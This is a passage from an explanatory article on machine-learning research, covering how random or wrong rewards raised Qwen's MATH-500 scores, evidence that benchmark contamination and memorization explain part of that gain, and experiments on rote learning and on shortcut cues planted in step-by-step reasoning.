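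| Solutions that received a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Those with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A random half | 21.4 points |
| Those with an answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards, which are unrelated to whether a solution is good, produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The same procedure usually did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

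Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes its solution as a Python program without running it. Before training, Qwen wrote 65% of its solutions this way, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, it wrote more than 90% this way. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have added only 8 points to overall accuracy, and going to 100% would have added less than 12, so something else must also have improved.

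Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling answers. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a more recent set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with 5 or 10 steps each. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined the model's performance. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence about MATH-500, because long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

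AIME, an annual mathematics competition, allows a fairer comparison because its format stays the same from year to year. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen completed the text of 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems. Random rewards raised its score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, while none of the incorrect or weak rewards raised its score on the 2025 problems by more than 4.5 points. This is consistent with Qwen recalling the 2024 problems, but with only 30 problems a year, the difference between those gains is about two problems.

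### How a reward without information could bring out stored answers

Training on random rewards pushes the probability of each solution up as often as down, but the pushes don't cancel out. Shao and colleagues, in a revised version of their paper, attribute this to clipping, a safety limit in the training method. Once a word's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, say 20%, clipping blocks further pushes in that direction but still allows pushes in the opposite one.

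For a word with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects balance. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so the probability can fall far enough to trigger the upward correction but can't rise far enough to trigger the downward one. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already very likely to produce. Shao and colleagues think this is code reasoning, and Wu and colleagues think it is memorized answers, but the mechanism would work for both.

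The prompt partly explains why Qwen scored so poorly before training if it had already stored the answers. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained version did much worse with the standard chat format than without it, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this difference.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside the model. As training on wrong rewards continued, Qwen assigned higher probabilities to the answers to MATH-500 problems but lower ones to the full text. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Copying activity from the trained model's middle layers into the untrained model restored much of the gain, and scaling certain units in those layers raised or lowered performance on the contaminated benchmarks. However, Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes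 part of what they set out to show. Some answers could also have become correct because of better formatting or more use of code.

They report that performance on the MinervaMath benchmark changed almost as dramatically as on MATH-500. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it completed only one of the 272. Qwen may have seen the problems in different wording, or its gain on MinervaMath may have little to do with memory.

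Others doubt that contamination is the main cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) notes that a model can be good at a kind of task without having seen the test, and that this seems to be the case on the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything directly, and that it mostly makes the model's answers less varied. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

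It is well established that Qwen's training data was contaminated with MATH-500 problems, so a gain on that benchmark is poor evidence of better reasoning. It is still uncertain how much of the gain came from recall. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues now recommend testing new training methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control, which would expose such gains whatever their cause.

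### Memorized errors and memorized facts

Recall can inflate a model's score without making its reasoning worse. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Du and colleagues (2025) that language models could memorize label noise by rote without harm to their reasoning about facts. The shape rule with fifty exceptions is a similar case.

Wu, Das and colleagues studied correct facts, using 100 invented pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and that person's mother. They trained a small model to repeat each pair with a meaningless symbol between the names. After 20 passes through the data, it answered ordinary questions about the pairs correctly 36% of the time. They then trained it for one more pass on half of the pairs with a single real question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". Accuracy rose to 76%, and the model could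 now answer questions about the other half of the pairs. It could also answer questions that were worded differently or asked in other languages.

More memorization helped the model generalize to new wordings. In one experiment, the model first saw pairs of authors and books 3, 6 or 20 times, then had the same short training on questions. Its accuracy on new wordings was 35%, 89% and 98%, respectively. The general result held for eight models from four families.

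The model generalized only in the narrow sense that it learned a new route to a stored fact. It did not work out any fact that it hadn't stored. No pattern could reveal an invented mother's name, so the model could learn it only by memorizing it. Bayat and colleagues worry about cases such as cows on sand, where a model stores the example instead of learning a pattern that exists.

### Shortcuts planted in written-out reasoning

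A model that writes out its steps can still take a shortcut, because the steps may contain a cue. To test this, researchers have to plant a cue while keeping the labels correct. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on problems such as whether two numbers add to at least 10. The shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. By their description, 70% of the training examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true one, so 7 + 1 can be labeled "at least 10". The model scored 19.4 out of 100 for robustness, but its training data contained systematic label errors as well as a shortcut.

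In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used correct labels to train small models to calculate nested expressions and give the last digit of the result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, of which only the 6 is kept, and adding 1 gives 7. One model's input at each step was everything written so far, as in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while a recursive model's input was only the current step and the results passed back to it.

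In six versions of the task, the researchers planted a cue that always matched the answer in training. In one, a value from an earlier step equaled the final answer. In another, the answer depended on whether it came at an odd or even position in the text. The researchers then changed the task so that the cue no longer reliably matched the answer.

| Planted cue | Step-by-step model, i.i.d. | Step-by-step model, cue broken | Answers that followed the cue | Recursive model, cue broken |
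| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer appears in an earlier step | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Odd or even position | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

Across all six versions, the step-by-step model scored at least 99.7% on i.i.d. data and at most 14.7% once the cue no longer worked. Its mistakes show that it relied on the cue. Its wrong answers matched the cue 70–99% of the time, whereas random guesses among the ten possible digits would match it about 10% of the time.

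The theory behind the experiment explains why i.i.d. accuracy gives no warning. If a rule takes L bits to describe and fits all n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on i.i.d. data ≤ (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error rate is about 1.4% for an intended rule of 200 bits and 0.4% for a shortcut of 50 bits. Simplicity protects against overfitting, so it is reasonable for a learner that prefers the shortest rule to choose the shortcut as long as new data come from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a learner finds a shortcut in the full text that is shorter than any rule based on the current step alone, it must get at least one step wrong when that step appears by itself, even though it got the same step right in training.

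The recursive model avoids these shortcuts because the cues lay outside the step it was working on and so were not in its input. This works only if someone knows which parts of the text are irrelevant, and it would not remove a cue inside the step. The planted cues also had no exceptions in training, so no training example contradicted the wrong rule that the step-by-step model learned.
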